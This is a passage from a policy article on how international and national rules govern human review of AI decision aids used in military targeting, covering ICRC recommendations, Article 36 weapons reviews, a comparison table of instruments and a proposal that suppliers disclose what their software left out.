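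The ICRC has written 16 preliminary, non-binding recommendations on decision aids, which cover omissions more fully than any official text. The ICRC says users should be able to see how much weight the aid gives to each dataset and how current the data are. Developers should record the limits of their tests, including whether they tested the aid only in simulations, and make this record available to users. Users should compare the aid's output with all other reasonably available intelligence, because other sources may show that the output is incomplete, and should never rely on it alone for a legal assessment. The ICRC also wants forces to slow down deliberately at certain points, and to suspend an aid when reviews after an operation reveal a serious problem.

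In Minab, the recommendation to cross-check would have helped more than the one about display, because commanders reportedly approved the site despite a warning that the data were old.

### Do legal reviews of new weapons reach decision aids?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new methods of warfare as well as new weapons. Software that proposes targets isn't obviously a weapon, but the ICRC reads "method" to include AI that influences how a force uses its weapons. On that reading, states must review a decision aid if it forms part of a weapon system or of the process in which they expect to use one. For other aids involved in decisions to use force or detain people, the ICRC says only that states should consider a review, at least as good practice.

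On this reading, Maven needs a review when it matches missiles to targets, but a program that only summarises reports may not need one. This distinction is awkward because the summary can determine which targets are available to match. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider how people will use a decision aid, including any automation bias, and to repeat the review when the aid's function or use changes.

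The United States isn't a party to the protocol, but its directive requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed in September 2026 shows that the amount of review can depend on whether a system is classed as a weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, while systems that aren't weapons, such as passive sensors, won't face extensive review. However, a crew that relies on a passive sensor may not know about a light aircraft that the sensor failed to detect.

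### Does anyone have to tell the reviewer what is missing?

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Does it cover decision aids? | What it asks of human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | The Pentagon | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate" judgement; training in the system's limitations |
| NSPM-11 | US national security agencies | Yes | The ability to monitor and correct systems |
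| US targeting doctrine (April 2026) | Guides US joint forces | Yes | Caution about AI outputs without oversight |
| British policy | The defence ministry | Yes | Appropriate understanding of systems and outputs |
| Israeli procedure | The Israeli military | Yes | Independent examination of each suggestion |
| Political Declaration | Nobody legally | Yes | Training, including on automation bias |
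| REAIM blueprint | Nobody legally | Yes | Appropriate human involvement |
| Geneva instrument | Nobody yet | Probably not | Still under discussion |
| ICRC recommendations | Nobody | Yes | Cross-checking against all reasonably available sources |
| Article 36 | Parties to Additional Protocol I | Some, in the ICRC's reading | Nothing of the individual reviewer; the state reviews the system |

None of these instruments explicitly requires anyone to tell a reviewer what the aid left out of a particular file. The duty to verify may oblige the reviewer to ask about gaps, but it doesn't oblige the supplier or the engineers to disclose them unasked. The ICRC's advice on data and test limits comes closest to such a requirement, but it isn't binding.

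A duty to disclose known gaps would be practical and wouldn't need a treaty. The White House has already told agencies to use contract clauses to stop suppliers from disabling military AI. The same contracts could require suppliers to state, with each proposed target, which relevant sources their software did not search and the age of those it did.
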